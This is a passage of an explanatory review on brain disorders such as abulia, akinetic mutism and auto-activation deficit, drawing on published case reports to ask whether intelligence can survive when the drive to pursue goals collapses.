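# Neurological cases where intelligence survives but goal pursuit collapses

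## The question, the terms and the brain systems involved

Some brain diseases and injuries sharply reduce how much a person does while sparing much of their ability to think. Patients can still reason, remember and answer questions, but they no longer start activities, or they start and soon stop, or they stay busy all day and finish nothing. Strokes, head injuries, tumors and degenerative illnesses such as Parkinson's disease can all produce the condition. The entry on abulia in the online medical reference StatPearls (2024) traces knowledge of this severe loss of initiative back to 1838.

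The following example is invented, but its features recur in published cases. A man of fifty-five, once a busy shopkeeper, sees a psychologist some months after a small stroke deep in the brain. He defines uncommon words, repeats strings of digits backward, finds the missing piece in a series of abstract patterns, and scores a little above average. The psychologist leaves the room to take a call. When she returns forty minutes later, he is still in the same chair. He tells her that he was not bored and was not thinking about anything. At home he washes, dresses and eats when his wife tells him to. The rest of the time he sits.

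Does general intelligence always come with drive? If the ability to solve hard problems brought with it the tendency to want things and pursue them, no patient would lose that tendency and keep the ability. Some patients look very much as if they have, but what we can conclude from their cases depends on how carefully their intelligence was measured and on exactly what they lost.

"Drive" is too coarse a word for the loss. Pursuing a goal takes at least four steps, and in principle a person can fail at any one of them:

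- **Valuing an outcome:** judging what it is worth at the moment, given what it will cost in effort and waiting.
- **Starting to act:** turning that judgment into movement, speech or deliberate thought.
- **Persisting:** keeping the activity going until the goal is reached or no longer worth reaching.
- **Organizing several goals over time:** deciding what comes first, what can wait and when to switch.

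The last of these draws most heavily on *executive function*, the processes that plan, sequence, monitor and switch behavior to reach a goal. A woman who wants to visit her sister abroad has to care about the visit, call to book a flight, keep trying if the first one is full, and fit the trip around her job and a dental appointment. Someone who never calls and someone who books three flights for the same day both fail to make the trip, but for different reasons.

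Researchers divide goal-directed behavior in different ways. In *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy*, Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues (2018) distinguish a system that computes value, a system that converts value into activation, and a motor system that produces the behavior, though they doubt that these are discrete parts of the brain. In *The anatomy of apathy*, Le Heron, Apps and Husain (2018) distinguish being willing to work, being willing to keep working, and learning what is worth the work. An earlier model by Brown and Pluck, which the review *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* summarizes, has even more stages between intention and completed action, including selecting suitable actions and inhibiting unsuitable ones.

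Some evidence also suggests that the steps are not independent. *Goal-directedness deficit in Huntington's disease* analyzed questionnaire scores for apathy and impulsive behavior from healthy people and people with Huntington's disease, an inherited degenerative illness. The analysis used principal components analysis, a statistical method that groups scores that tend to rise and fall together. Problems with attention, planning, initiation and perseverance fell into one group, the only one on which patients scored worse than healthy participants. The steps may well fail together in a disease that damages tissue widely, but a questionnaire cannot show whether a small injury in a particular place would impair one step and spare the others. According to *Disordered Decision Making*, a review on the same disease, behavioral and physiological studies do distinguish the phases of motivated behavior,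 although the networks behind them share much of their anatomy.

### What an intelligence test samples

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. He explained the pattern by a common factor, *general intelligence*, or *g*. In the simplest version of the model, a person's standardized score on test *j* is

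z<sub>j</sub> = λ<sub>j</sub>g + s<sub>j</sub>

where λ<sub>j</sub>, the test's loading, expresses how strongly the test depends on *g*, and s<sub>j</sub> covers everything peculiar to that test, including measurement error. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to one another and to *g*, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore correlate at 0.56.

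The factor *g* describes differences among people and can't be observed directly in a single patient. A psychologist estimates it from a handful of tests. An IQ score summarizes the results on a scale where the average for the person's age is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The widely used Wechsler scales include tests of vocabulary, reasoning with patterns, short-term memory and processing speed.

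Brain damage does not affect all components of intelligence in the same way. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to solve new problems where earlier learning is little help. Psychologists often measure it with Raven's Matrices, a test in which people choose the figure that completes a grid of abstract designs. *Crystallized intelligence* is acquired knowledge and skill, such as vocabulary. After a brain injury, a retired lawyer may keep her excellent vocabulary but find new problems much harder, and an IQ that averages the two abilities can hide the change. This matters for the cases in this report because frontal damage can lower fluid intelligence.

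The boundary between intelligence and executive function is also unclear. Le Moyne College's course notes, *PSY 448 Clinical Neuropsychology* (2025), describe the psychologist Adele Diamond's scheme, in which the higher executive functions are reasoning, problem-solving and planning, and fluid intelligence is the same as reasoning and problem-solving. Under this scheme, a patient could lose the ability to plan but keep fluid intelligence, though the two abilities would be closely related and many real tasks would require both.

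During an intelligence test, the examiner tells the patient what to do, shows an example, says when to begin, presents one item at a time, offers some encouragement and decides when to move on. Most items take seconds or minutes. Of the four steps above, the examiner does nearly all the organizing and most of the starting, and the patient needs to value the outcome only enough to cooperate. According to MedLink's *Executive dysfunction*, the neuropsychologist Muriel Lezak made a related distinction in 1983, using "executive functioning" to separate cognitive abilities from how, or whether, a person goes about doing something. An intelligence test gives very little information about whether a person will do so.

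Research on healthy people suggests why the setting might matter so much. Based on questionnaire data, *The relationship between apathy and impulsivity in large population samples* hypothesizes that some people have trouble generating options for themselves but act readily once a simple course of action is available or someone else proposes one. The hypothesis is about the general population, but it fits the shopkeeper rather well.

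A high score is good evidence that the ability is present, at least while someone else supplies the goal. A low score from a very passive patient is harder to interpret, because the patient may have reasoned poorly, answered too slowly or given up. StatPearls lists long delays in responding and a reduced ability to persist with a task among the criteria for abulia, and both lower scores on a timed test. If anything, tests are likely to underestimate these patients' intelligence.

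### From apathy to akinetic mutism

Clinicians commonly arrange the disorders by severity. Marin and Wilkosz (2005), in *Disorders of diminished motivation*, name three major syndromes.

*Apathy*, the mildest of these conditions, is a lasting reduction in self-generated, goal-directed activity compared with the person's earlier behavior, so someone who never had hobbies is not apathetic just for having none now. People with apathy still start and pursue things, but less often, for less time and with less intensity. *Abulia* is a severe loss of initiative in action, speech and thought. In *akinetic mutism*, the most severe condition, an awake patient who is not paralyzed hardly moves or speaks. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens, 2020) reports that Marin and Wilkosz regard these conditions as regions of one continuum,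 with abulia becoming akinetic mutism if it worsens and apathy if it improves.

Not everyone uses these terms this way. StatPearls treats apathy as "abulia minor" and akinetic mutism as "abulia major." When Vijayaraghavan and colleagues surveyed 25 British neurologists and psychiatrists in 2002, 32% thought abulia differed from apathy, 44% thought it did not, and the rest were unsure. MDedge's *Disorders of diminished motivation* reports that American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, does not list these conditions as disorders, and that some authorities prefer separate diagnoses to a single spectrum. Because usage varies, what the patient did is a better guide to severity than the word "abulia" in an old case report.

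Patients with *auto-activation deficit* lose self-started action and thought, but prompting temporarily reverses the loss. The syndrome has an especially large number of names, including athymhormia, psychic akinesia, and loss of psychic self-activation, a term from the French neurologist Dominique Laplane. Palmisano and colleagues describe a feeling of "mental emptiness" in these patients, along with flattened emotion and indifference to former interests. The syndrome is hard to place on the severity scale because the same person can look close to akinetic mutism when alone and nearly normal in conversation.

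Inactivity has many other causes, and a clinician has to exclude them. Depression is the easiest to confuse with apathy. A depressed person typically has a low mood and bleak thoughts, while an apathetic person may feel well. Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues quote an apathetic woman with disease of the brain's small vessels who laughed easily, called her mood good and said of reading, "I keep threatening to pick up a book but I just don't get there." The two conditions can also occur together. The same review reports a 38% prevalence of apathy in depression, so finding one does not exclude the other.

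Akinetic mutism differs from paralysis in that the senses and the pathways to the muscles still work. The eyes may follow objects around the room, and some patients give short but appropriate answers. StatPearls also mentions the neurologist Miller Fisher's observation that people with abulia who are nearly silent face to face sometimes talk fluently and at length on the telephone, which they could not do if the larynx were paralyzed. Parkinson's disease is harder to classify because it slows movement directly and often causes apathy too.

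Patients with akinetic mutism are awake, so their inactivity cannot be explained by reduced consciousness, as in coma or delirium. Their intelligence is very hard to measure while the state lasts, because a person who barely speaks or moves cannot take an IQ test. Better evidence on intelligence has to come from people who are less severely affected, or from patients who have improved enough to be tested.

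The psychiatrist Robert Marin, in *Differential diagnosis and classification of apathy*, defined apathy as diminished motivation that does not result from a lowered level of consciousness, cognitive impairment or emotional distress. This definition is sensible in a clinic, but using it to study whether drive and intelligence can separate comes close to assuming the answer. A researcher who admits only patients whose inactivity has no cognitive explanation can expect to find their cognition fairly intact. The broader definition of apathy given above has no cognitive criterion, so it leaves the question open.

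### The frontal lobes, the basal ganglia and the loops between them

Most of the damage in these disorders is in the frontal lobes or in structures connected to them. The relevant parts of the frontal surface are the lateral frontal cortex, on the outer side of each lobe; the orbital frontal cortex, just above the eye sockets; and the medial frontal cortex, on the inner wall where the two hemispheres face each other. The *anterior cingulate cortex* is a strip of that inner wall. As a rough guide, Palmisano and colleagues link the orbital and lower medial regions to valuing outcomes and learning from reward, and the lateral region to keeping thought and action in line with internal goals. They suggest that the anterior cingulate is involved in judging whether something is worth the effort and in sustaining that effort.

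The *basal ganglia* are structures beneath the cortex that help select and start actions. Their main input region is the striatum, which includes the caudate nucleus and, at the bottom, the ventral striatum. A main output region is the internal part of the globus pallidus, which sends signals to the thalamus, a relay near the center of the brain. The thalamus then sends signals back to the frontal cortex, completing the loop.

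Several such loops run side by side. In the 1980s Garrett Alexander and colleagues proposed five: one for body movement, one for eye movement, and one each for the dorsolateral frontal cortex (the upper part of the outer side), the lateral orbital cortex, and the anterior cingulate together with the medial orbital cortex. More recent reviews, such as *Apathy in Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, often reduce them to three: a sensorimotor loop, an associative loop (planning and reasoning) and a limbic loop (emotion and reward). Because each loop is a circuit, damage at one point can disturb the rest of it. A stroke in the thalamus or the caudate can produce behavior that looks like the result of frontal damage in someone whose frontal cortex is intact.

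Midbrain cells send the chemical messenger *dopamine* to the ventral striatum and the frontal cortex, where it adjusts signalling. Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues distinguish at least two dopamine signals. Bursts and dips in the midbrain cells' firing, lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds, track the *prediction error*, the value of what happened minus the value expected, and the brain uses them to learn which actions are rewarding. Slower changes in the level of dopamine seem to regulate how vigorously a person works toward a goal. A shortage could therefore leave someone with too little activation to pursue a goal, even when they know it is worth pursuing.

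Scans support this picture across different diseases. Le Heron, Apps and Husain reviewed imaging studies of Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease, stroke and other conditions, and found that apathy was most consistently associated with disruption of the upper anterior cingulate and the ventral striatum. In one series they cite, of 100 consecutive strokes in the territory of the artery that supplies the medial frontal cortex, 43% led to apathy, so damage in that territory is not enough by itself to cause it.

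### Three kinds of apathy

The most influential attempt to match types of inactivity to parts of these loops is that of Levy and Dubois (2006), in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*. They define apathy by behavior alone, as a quantitative reduction in voluntary, goal-directed acts, and divide it by the process that has broken down. ("Prefrontal" refers to the frontal cortex in front of the areas that control movement.)

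| Kind of apathy | What fails | Frontal region | Deep region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional-affective | Linking emotional signals to present or coming behavior | Orbital and medial prefrontal cortex | Ventral striatum and ventral pallidum |
| Cognitive | Working out the plan that an action needs | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Upper part of the caudate nucleus |
| Auto-activation | Starting thoughts and actions oneself, with responses to outside prompting relatively spared | Upper medial prefrontal cortex | Internal globus pallidus on both sides, or the thalamus near the midline on both sides |

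The regions for the first two kinds, and the pallidal damage in auto-activation deficit, come from Levy and Dubois's own summary. Palmisano and colleagues report that Levy and Dubois's proposal also includes the thalamic and medial frontal sites.

Levy and Dubois explain the effect of pallidal damage in terms of signal and noise. The internal globus pallidus normally inhibits the thalamus, so on a simple view destroying it should produce more action. On their account, however, the basal ganglia amplify the signal that matters at the moment so that the frontal cortex can distinguish it from competing signals. When their output is damaged, that contrast disappears, and the frontal cortex has trouble selecting, starting, maintaining and changing programs of action. A strong external command might still get through when a faint internal impulse does not. Levy and Dubois explain apathy in Parkinson's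 disease in a similar way, with loss of dopamine blurring the signals in space and time.

Emotional-affective apathy corresponds fairly well to a failure of valuing, auto-activation deficit to a failure of starting, and cognitive apathy to a failure of organizing. Persistence has no category of its own. Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues object that nobody has shown how the three components map onto the systems that produce normal motivation, even though many questionnaires now have subscales named after them. Palmisano and colleagues cite a study by Paradiso and colleagues in which patients with lateral prefrontal damage had more symptoms of apathy than patients with medial damage, which is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on the medial wall. *Fronto-motor circuits linked to effort-based decision-making and apathy in healthy subjects* treats apathy as a network disorder that no single region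 can explain.

The classification still helps in interpreting the evidence, because the three kinds of apathy bear differently on whether drive can be separated from intelligence. Patients with cognitive apathy have lost the ability to construct a plan, which is close to what tests of fluid intelligence measure, so their inactivity may be partly a failure of intelligence. Auto-activation deficit is more likely to show a separation. If a patient reasons well when asked a question and stops when the questions stop, the ability to reason was evidently still present during the silence.

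## Case reports of patients who stop acting unless prompted

Neurologists first learned about these disorders from single patients. A good case report describes what the patient did before and after the brain damage, where the damage is, and how well the patient can still think. Reports on akinetic mutism usually lack information about the patient's thinking.

### Akinetic mutism

*Free Will, Freedom of Choice and Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* credits Hugh Cairns, an Oxford neurosurgeon, with the first description of akinetic mutism, in 1941. His patient, a 14-year-old girl, had a cyst in the third ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity between the two halves of the thalamus. Today I Found Out's *Elsie Nicks and Akinetic Mutism* (2015) retells her story. She had become drowsy and apathetic, often looked awake without seeming aware of anything, and spoke only in rare "whispered monosyllables."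 She improved when Cairns drained the cyst but relapsed when it refilled. The same thing happened after he drained it twice more, so he removed it. Within eight months, her headaches and mutism were gone.

This case comes close to an experiment, because her behavior changed as the pressure on her brain rose and fell. Her ability to speak evidently survived the periods when she did not use it. The case is much weaker evidence about her intelligence. She was drowsy, and after the first drainage she remembered nothing of the episode, so the cyst had probably disturbed her wakefulness or memory as well as her drive. The retelling is also a popular article with no test results.

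Recent reports can include just as little testing. *Unique Presentation of Akinetic Mutism and Coexisting Thyroid Storm Relating to Stroke* (Kurukumbi, Dang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 48-year-old woman who was seriously ill with an overactive thyroid and had large strokes in the territory of both anterior cerebral arteries, which supply the medial frontal cortex. She was alert and her eyes followed objects, but she did not respond to commands. Her doctors made the diagnosis from the scan and the physical examination, and the report contains no cognitive scores. Arnts, van Erp and colleagues point out in *On the pathophysiology and treatment of akinetic mutism* (2020) that even short screening tests have limited value in patients who cannot speak or move.

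Doctors can at least question patients who recover. The best-known answer came from a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who wrote with Gary Van Hoesen about emotional disturbances after damage to this part of the frontal lobe. Arnts and colleagues report that when she was asked why she had not talked during her illness, she replied that "nothing ever came to mind." They think her answer suggests a complete absence of thinking or reasoning, which seems to go too far. A person who had thoughts but did not remember them would give the same answer, and Cairns's patient shows that amnesia for the episode can happen. Even if no thoughts came to her on their own, she might still have been able to work something out when asked.

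In the discussion section of *Case Report*, a paper mainly about a different patient, de França, Barreto and colleagues (2022) describe a man whose doctors believed he was in a coma. He had bled into the upper brainstem and lay still with his eyes shut. Several days later, a junior doctor casually asked him to open his mouth and was shocked to find him awake and fully aware of his surroundings. He couldn't open his eyes because the hemorrhage had destroyed the nerve cells and fibers that control this movement, but nothing comparable explained why he had never tried to make contact, even to ask for help. De França and colleagues call him abulic, rather than akinetic and mute, because he answered with gestures whenever someone prompted him. These gestures showed that he understood what people said to him, but not how well he reasoned.

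### A circuit that loses its power

The damage in these patients was in quite different places: beside the third ventricle, in the medial frontal lobes and in the upper brainstem. Arnts and colleagues explain the similar results by the loops between the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia. They compare the frontal cortex, and the anterior cingulate in particular, to a battery that supplies the energy for turning decisions into behavior. The striatum needs input from this cortex and from dopamine cells in the midbrain. If it loses that input, they propose, the following happens:

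1. The striatum stops restraining the internal globus pallidus, which then fires continuously.
2. The pallidum strongly inhibits the thalamus.
3. The thalamus sends less excitation to the frontal cortex.
4. Frontal activity falls further, and the state sustains itself.

Cairns's case fits a dopamine explanation reasonably well. He suspected damage to fibers running alongside the third ventricle, and forty years later Ross and Stewart identified such fibers as dopamine pathways from the midbrain. Excess fluid in the ventricles can also cause akinetic mutism, and draining it can relieve the symptoms. In rabbits, swelling of the ventricles reduced dopamine release in the striatum and elsewhere.

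The account does not easily explain the effects of damage to the pallidum, however. *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder* describes a patient who had akinetic mutism after strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides, without the movement problems that usually follow basal ganglia strokes. On this account, destroying the pallidum should make the thalamus more active, not less. Arnts and colleagues acknowledge this paradox when they discuss a related model. Levy and Dubois's signal-and-noise explanation of apathy avoids it.

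Almost every site on the circuit also has counterexamples. Surgeons treating aneurysms have tied off both anterior cerebral arteries in many patients. This usually causes a stroke in the anterior cingulate, yet those patients did not develop akinetic mutism. Other people have had extensive damage to the caudate on both sides without losing motivation. Arnts and colleagues suspect that the dramatic cases also require damage to neighboring frontal areas, especially those that prepare movement. Their circuit explains why injuries in many places can produce the same state, but it does not predict which patients will develop it.

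### Laplane's patients and the woman on the beach

Patients with auto-activation deficit are easier to test because they talk when spoken to. Much of what follows comes from the neurologist Michel Habib's 2004 review of their cases, *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*.

In 1981 Dominique Laplane and his colleagues in Paris reported on a patient who had brain damage after a wasp sting. The patient did nothing, despite normal muscle strength, and described having no spontaneous thoughts at all, which caused no particular suffering. The doctors were surprised to find the patient's intellectual abilities intact. A year later they described someone with similar symptoms after carbon monoxide poisoning, who was totally inactive but acted properly on command. This patient's CT scans showed damage to the pallidum on both sides.

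*Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) adds three patients who had recovered from brain illness caused by toxic substances. All three had damage on both sides of the brain, mainly within the globus pallidus, and little or no trouble with movement. Laplane and colleagues judged their intellectual capacities normal and found that their inactivity could be reversed when someone stimulated them.

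Also in 1984, André Ali-Chérif's group in Marseille described three patients with pallidal damage from carbon monoxide. The youngest was a woman of 19. One morning her parents left her on a bench in their village square for a short rest, and she was still there several hours later, after sunset. On another day they left her on the beach under an umbrella. She stayed where she was when the shade moved, and she burned badly. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* almost certainly describes the same case, though it gives the patient's age as 18. It adds that she felt the heat and had second-degree burns.

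Ali-Chérif and his colleagues noticed that their patients had trouble starting actions and also tended to stop partway unless someone kept them going. With enough encouragement, the patients did things correctly. Of the four steps of goal pursuit, they failed at starting and persisting, even in simple habits that needed hardly any organizing.

### The police officer and the professor

Habib describes two of his own patients, whom he and Michel Poncet first reported in 1988. Both had several very small strokes affecting the caudate nucleus on both sides of the brain.

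One patient, a 64-year-old retired police officer, had become inactive over two or three weeks. He moved little, walked somewhat like a person with Parkinson's disease, made no plans and showed no concern for himself or his relatives. He said he was not sad or anxious and had no spontaneous thoughts. His neuropsychological test results were normal except for moderate impairment on two tests of frontal function, the Stroop test (naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color) and the Wisconsin card sorting test.

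The other was a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and enjoyed gardening, reading and good food. "I just lack spirit, energy. I have no go," he told his doctor. He could still do some of his teaching by routine, and he attended board meetings but never spoke first. Habib followed him for more than seven years and saw no change. In that time the professor never began a conversation with him. He would sit facing the doctor, motionless and silent, until he was asked a question, and then answer briefly and very appropriately.

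The professor's memory was intact, his concentration was normal, and his intellectual functioning was, in Habib's words, at a "high level," though the review gives no IQ. But he did very badly on the Wisconsin test, in which a person sorts cards by color, shape or number without being told which is the rule. The examiner says only whether each choice is right, and later changes the rule without warning. After 50 trials, the professor had not found even the first rule.

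His poor performance on the card test may count against the claim that his intelligence survived, because finding a hidden rule from feedback is problem-solving, which is close to the definition of fluid intelligence. But unlike in most intelligence tests, the examiner never says what to look for, so the person has to think of possible rules and try them out. A man who generates no thoughts of his own might fail for that reason, even if he could apply any rule he was given. The card test alone can't show which explanation is right, so the evidence that his intellect was preserved is strongest for tasks that someone else had defined.

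*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* describes a milder case. After strokes in both internal pallidums, the patient, KD, lost his job and then lacked the motivation even to claim unemployment benefit.

### Mr. M, and needs that do not lead to action

The most famous patient with auto-activation deficit is known only as Mr. M. According to Scientific American, he dived into his pool on a hot day, took a couple of powerful strokes and stopped. He breathed out, sank to the bottom and stared ahead. He realized that he was drowning and that a few strong kicks would save him, but he did not kick. His daughter saw him from the house and jumped in. Seeing her roused him, and he pushed himself to the surface just as she reached him. He told his family, "I just didn't want to swim anymore."

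Within a few weeks the patient was spending whole days in bed without getting bored or impatient. His family had to tell him to eat, dress and shower. He never complained of hunger, and his wife believed he would have starved without her. Doctors found two large brain tumors. The larger one, in the left hemisphere, pressed on the basal ganglia.

If the account is accurate, Mr. M understood his situation and knew what would fix it, so ignorance of the danger cannot explain what he did. He had also started swimming without help, so his problem in the pool was failing to keep going. But the story depends on his own recollection, reported in a magazine article that gives no test scores for him. Two large tumors also provide much less precise evidence about which brain areas are responsible than the professor's tiny strokes do.

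The article claims that such patients feel hunger and pain but lack the will to react. The young woman's sunburn supports the claim about pain, but Habib's patients are evidence against the claim about hunger. The professor said he had "no appetite, no need for eating" and ate on principle. The police officer never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any, and ate food he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as food he used to enjoy. The need for food, or at least its value, seems to have faded in both men, so a failure to start acting would explain only part of their behavior.

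### Empty minds, flat feelings and counting

When asked what they are thinking about, many of these patients say "nothing." Habib asked the professor this question after each long silence and always got the same answer. *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* reports mental emptiness in only some patients with auto-activation deficit, so it is common but not universal.

Emotion usually fades as well. Scientific American quotes a formerly fun-loving 70-year-old teacher on her nephew's death. She still recognized it as tragic and said it would once have devastated her. "But now," she said, "it's really not such a big deal." Laplane described such patients' feelings as more intellectual than emotional. The psychologist Bernard Baars (2002), commenting on a review of the syndrome, wrote that patients have "too much peace of mind."

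Some patients also have repetitive habits that seem inconsistent with an empty mind. One of Laplane's early patients felt an "absolute necessity" to count until reaching a multiple of nine. Another lay in bed counting the ceiling tiles and could not stop. Two of the three people in the 1984 report had repetitive behavior resembling compulsions. Habib considers such habits inessential to the diagnosis, but they matter for interpreting the word "empty," because a person who keeps counting tiles is starting and sustaining a mental activity without help. These patients may lack thought that progresses toward a goal while still being capable of simple, repetitive mental activity.

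All these reports of emptiness rely on the patient's memory, because a doctor can learn what a patient experienced during the silent hours only by asking afterward. The question itself also prompts the patient to think. The long, motionless silences are better evidence because anyone in the room can observe them, but they directly show only that the patient did nothing.

### What prompting restores

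Laplane and Dubois (2001) write in *Auto-Activation Deficit* that outside stimulation can totally reverse the deficit and activate normal patterns of response. The study of dreaming, however, describes the loss as partially reversible, and Habib notes that in some cases even outside stimulation fails to produce appropriate behavior.

In 2000, Sebastiaan Engelborghs and colleagues published the case of a successful traveling salesman, aged 58, who had small strokes in the thalamus on both sides of the brain. Every morning he stayed in bed until someone encouraged him to get up and dress. Once dressed, he went back to bed or sat in an armchair for the rest of the day. When others got him to start an activity, he stopped as soon as they stopped encouraging him.

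Patients with this syndrome also depend on prompting during formal testing. Scientific American reports that they pass intelligence and memory tests "as long as the examiner keeps urging them to continue." Encouragement cannot give someone the answer to a matrix puzzle, so urging alone does not account for a good score. But the published average for a test comes from people who needed much less urging, so comparing a patient's score with that average somewhat favors the patient.

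According to the magazine, a spoken request can work when an inner need does not because language can activate the frontal lobe by routes that bypass the damaged basal ganglia. Habib proposes that the limbic loop, which handles emotion and reward, normally drives the loops for movement and thought. Damage to it would leave the other two loops intact but idle until an outside prompt activated them. A conference abstract by Shugar, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compares the difficulty in starting a thought to freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease, in which the feet seem stuck to the floor. *Disconnecting force from money* describes an experiment that separated instructed effort from effort for a reward to test whether these patients fail to turn expected rewards into action.

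### Does the whole frontal cortex slow down?

Laplane thought that the damaged basal ganglia fail to activate the frontal cortex, and brain scans of some of his patients showed moderately reduced frontal activity. Habib instead thinks that the brain has a separate motivation system, centered on the limbic loop, which can fail while the cortex still works. A general slowing of the frontal cortex should impair reasoning and planning as well as drive, whereas damage to a separate motivation system could leave reasoning and planning intact.

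Two pieces of evidence support Habib's view. The police officer had relatively low blood flow in the basal ganglia but no significant change in the frontal cortex. The salesman's case is more persuasive. His memory and abstract reasoning were also impaired at first, but those impairments gradually disappeared over twelve months, while his inactivity did not change at all. If one general slowdown had caused both problems, they should have improved together.

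But the salesman's scans continued to show low blood flow in the medial frontal cortex as well as the caudate. A modified version of Laplane's view, in which only part of the frontal cortex becomes underactive, could therefore still explain his case. His recovery supports the idea that reasoning and drive can separate more strongly than it supports either theory of the mechanism.

*Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who had auto-activation deficit, poor executive function and a tendency to confabulate (produce false memories without intending to deceive) after strokes in both thalami and the right putamen. A scan showed reduced blood flow in the basal ganglia and thalamus but not in the cortex, so planning, too, can fail while the cortex looks normal on this kind of scan.

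### A patient whose drive came back

*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes a man, LD, who, unlike the salesman, recovered much of his drive while many of his cognitive problems remained. The researchers also tested LD more thoroughly than most patients with this syndrome.

LD was a 26-year-old kitchen aide with eight years of schooling. A heroin overdose stopped his circulation, and he spent 15 days in a coma. When he woke, he did not speak or act unless someone stimulated him. When his doctors asked directly, he told them that his mind felt completely empty. He spoke so faintly and quickly that he was hard to understand, but he could speak louder for a while when asked. Several drugs, including levodopa, made no difference.

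Scans showed damage on both sides of the brain, mostly in the putamen and toward the front and top of the striatum. The ventral striatum, which the limbic loop passes through, was largely spared. The pallidum was also damaged more in its upper part. Blood flow was reduced in the prefrontal cortex on both sides, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory, had shrunk somewhat.

At 4 months LD's lack of initiative was so severe that the examiners could complete only part of the test battery. They tested him again at 15 and 36 months, with the following results:

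| Test | Healthy people | 15 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's Matrices | 100 ± 15 | 99 | 92 |
| Wechsler verbal scale | 100 ± 15 | 79 | 84 |
| Word list, recall without cues | 39 ± 5 | 15 | 13 |
| Word list, recall with and without cues combined | 46 ± 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Producing words by first letter | 16 ± 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Producing words by category | 23 ± 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Wisconsin test (modified), categories completed | 5 ± 1 | 2 | 3 |
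| California sorting test, rules named correctly | 14 ± 2 | 2 | 3 |
| California sorting test, score with explicit cues | 23 ± 1 | 24 | 24 |

Between 15 and 36 months, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. At three years he chose movies to watch, shopped regularly, and said he had more thoughts, felt things more strongly and was dreaming again. But his score for "apragmatism," roughly the inability to carry out practical activities, improved by only 15%, and he still depended on other people to plan anything complicated.

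He also told his doctors that his compulsions and obsessive thoughts had gone, but his scores on the scale for them were unchanged and still abnormal. Patients' own descriptions may therefore be unreliable in other cases where they are the only evidence.

LD's score of 99 on Raven's Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence, is the most useful result for separating drive from intelligence. He got this almost exactly average score at 15 months, before most of his recovery in drive. By 36 months his drive had improved greatly, but his ability to solve matrices had not. His score was 7 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance.

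Cues improved LD's memory and sorting, much as outside help improved other patients' daily activity. He recalled about a third as many words as a healthy person when he had to retrieve them himself, but came much closer to normal with category cues. On the California test he could name very few of the sorting rules, but with explicit cues he scored as well as healthy people. His cognition was still not normal, as his verbal score was low and he remained slow and poor at several executive tasks.

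Riveros and colleagues describe his cognitive deficits as stable apart from slight improvements in word production and forming concepts. That seems to understate his gains in word production a little. He produced three times as many words by first letter at 36 months as he had at 15, and nearly twice as many by category. Of all the tests in the table, these two depend most on producing one response after another without help, so returning drive should affect them most. His gains on them may reflect the same recovery that got him shopping again. The separation between drive and executive function in his case is real but incomplete.

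The researchers attribute the uneven recovery to the position of the damage. They propose that the upper part of the circuit, which serves cognition, was permanently destroyed, while the lower part, which serves motivation, was injured but survived. The surviving tissue is visible on the scan, but the researchers inferred from his behavior that it had stopped working and then recovered, because they had no scans tracking its activity over time.

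Other patients give the idea some support. Riveros and colleagues cite one with damage to the upper pallidum on both sides, who had executive problems but no loss of self-activation, and another with damage to the lower pallidum, who had a behavioral disorder without executive problems. A third patient had damage to the lower pallidum after a methadone overdose. Tests found normal cognition, including executive function, but the patient was sad, hopeless and full of guilt, symptoms that resembled severe depression rather than mental emptiness.

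### How typical are these patients?

Riveros and colleagues report that executive problems often accompany auto-activation deficit, and they found very few other published patients in whom motivation and cognition were dissociated. Both of Habib's patients with caudate damage had trouble with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. He considers relatively pure cases rare and thinks that loss of motivation usually comes with problems of memory, attention or behavior. No one seems to have counted how many patients with the syndrome have fully normal executive function.

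Published cases probably exaggerate how often intelligence survives, because doctors write up patients who surprise them, and a man who reasons well but sits motionless all day is more surprising than one who has become slow, forgetful and inactive. These cases also reveal little about how many people with the same damage remain active. Bhatia and Marsden (1994), in *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, reviewed patients with damage confined to these structures and found abulia in 28% of those with caudate lesions but only 10% of those with lesions of the lentiform nucleus, which consists of the putamen and the globus pallidus. Nearly half of the lentiform group had dystonia, a disorder of abnormal muscle contractions. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues likewise observed in 1989 that basal ganglia damage can cause purely motor problems, purely behavioral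 ones or both.

Rates of abulia also depend on how researchers define it. Habib cites a series of 25 patients with strokes or hemorrhages of the caudate in which 15 had abulia, but the definition included fatigue and slowness to answer questions. Some of those patients had damage on only one side, as did 15 of the 18 patients with caudate damage and abulia in the 1994 review. Habib suspects that one-sided damage causes only a temporary loss of motivation and that the severe, lasting form requires damage on both sides.

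Selection does not by itself defeat the argument for separability, because one patient with preserved intelligence and no drive would show that the combination is possible, however rare. But that patient has to be tested well, and the testing should include some estimate of the person's ability before the injury. LD's verbal score of 79 might be a result of the cardiac arrest, or he might have scored about the same before it, after eight years of school. The professor could have lost a good deal of ability and still have reached the "high level" that impressed his neurologist. An intelligence score from before his strokes would show whether he had, but healthy 60-year-old professors rarely take intelligence tests.

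## Patients with high test scores who cannot organize their lives

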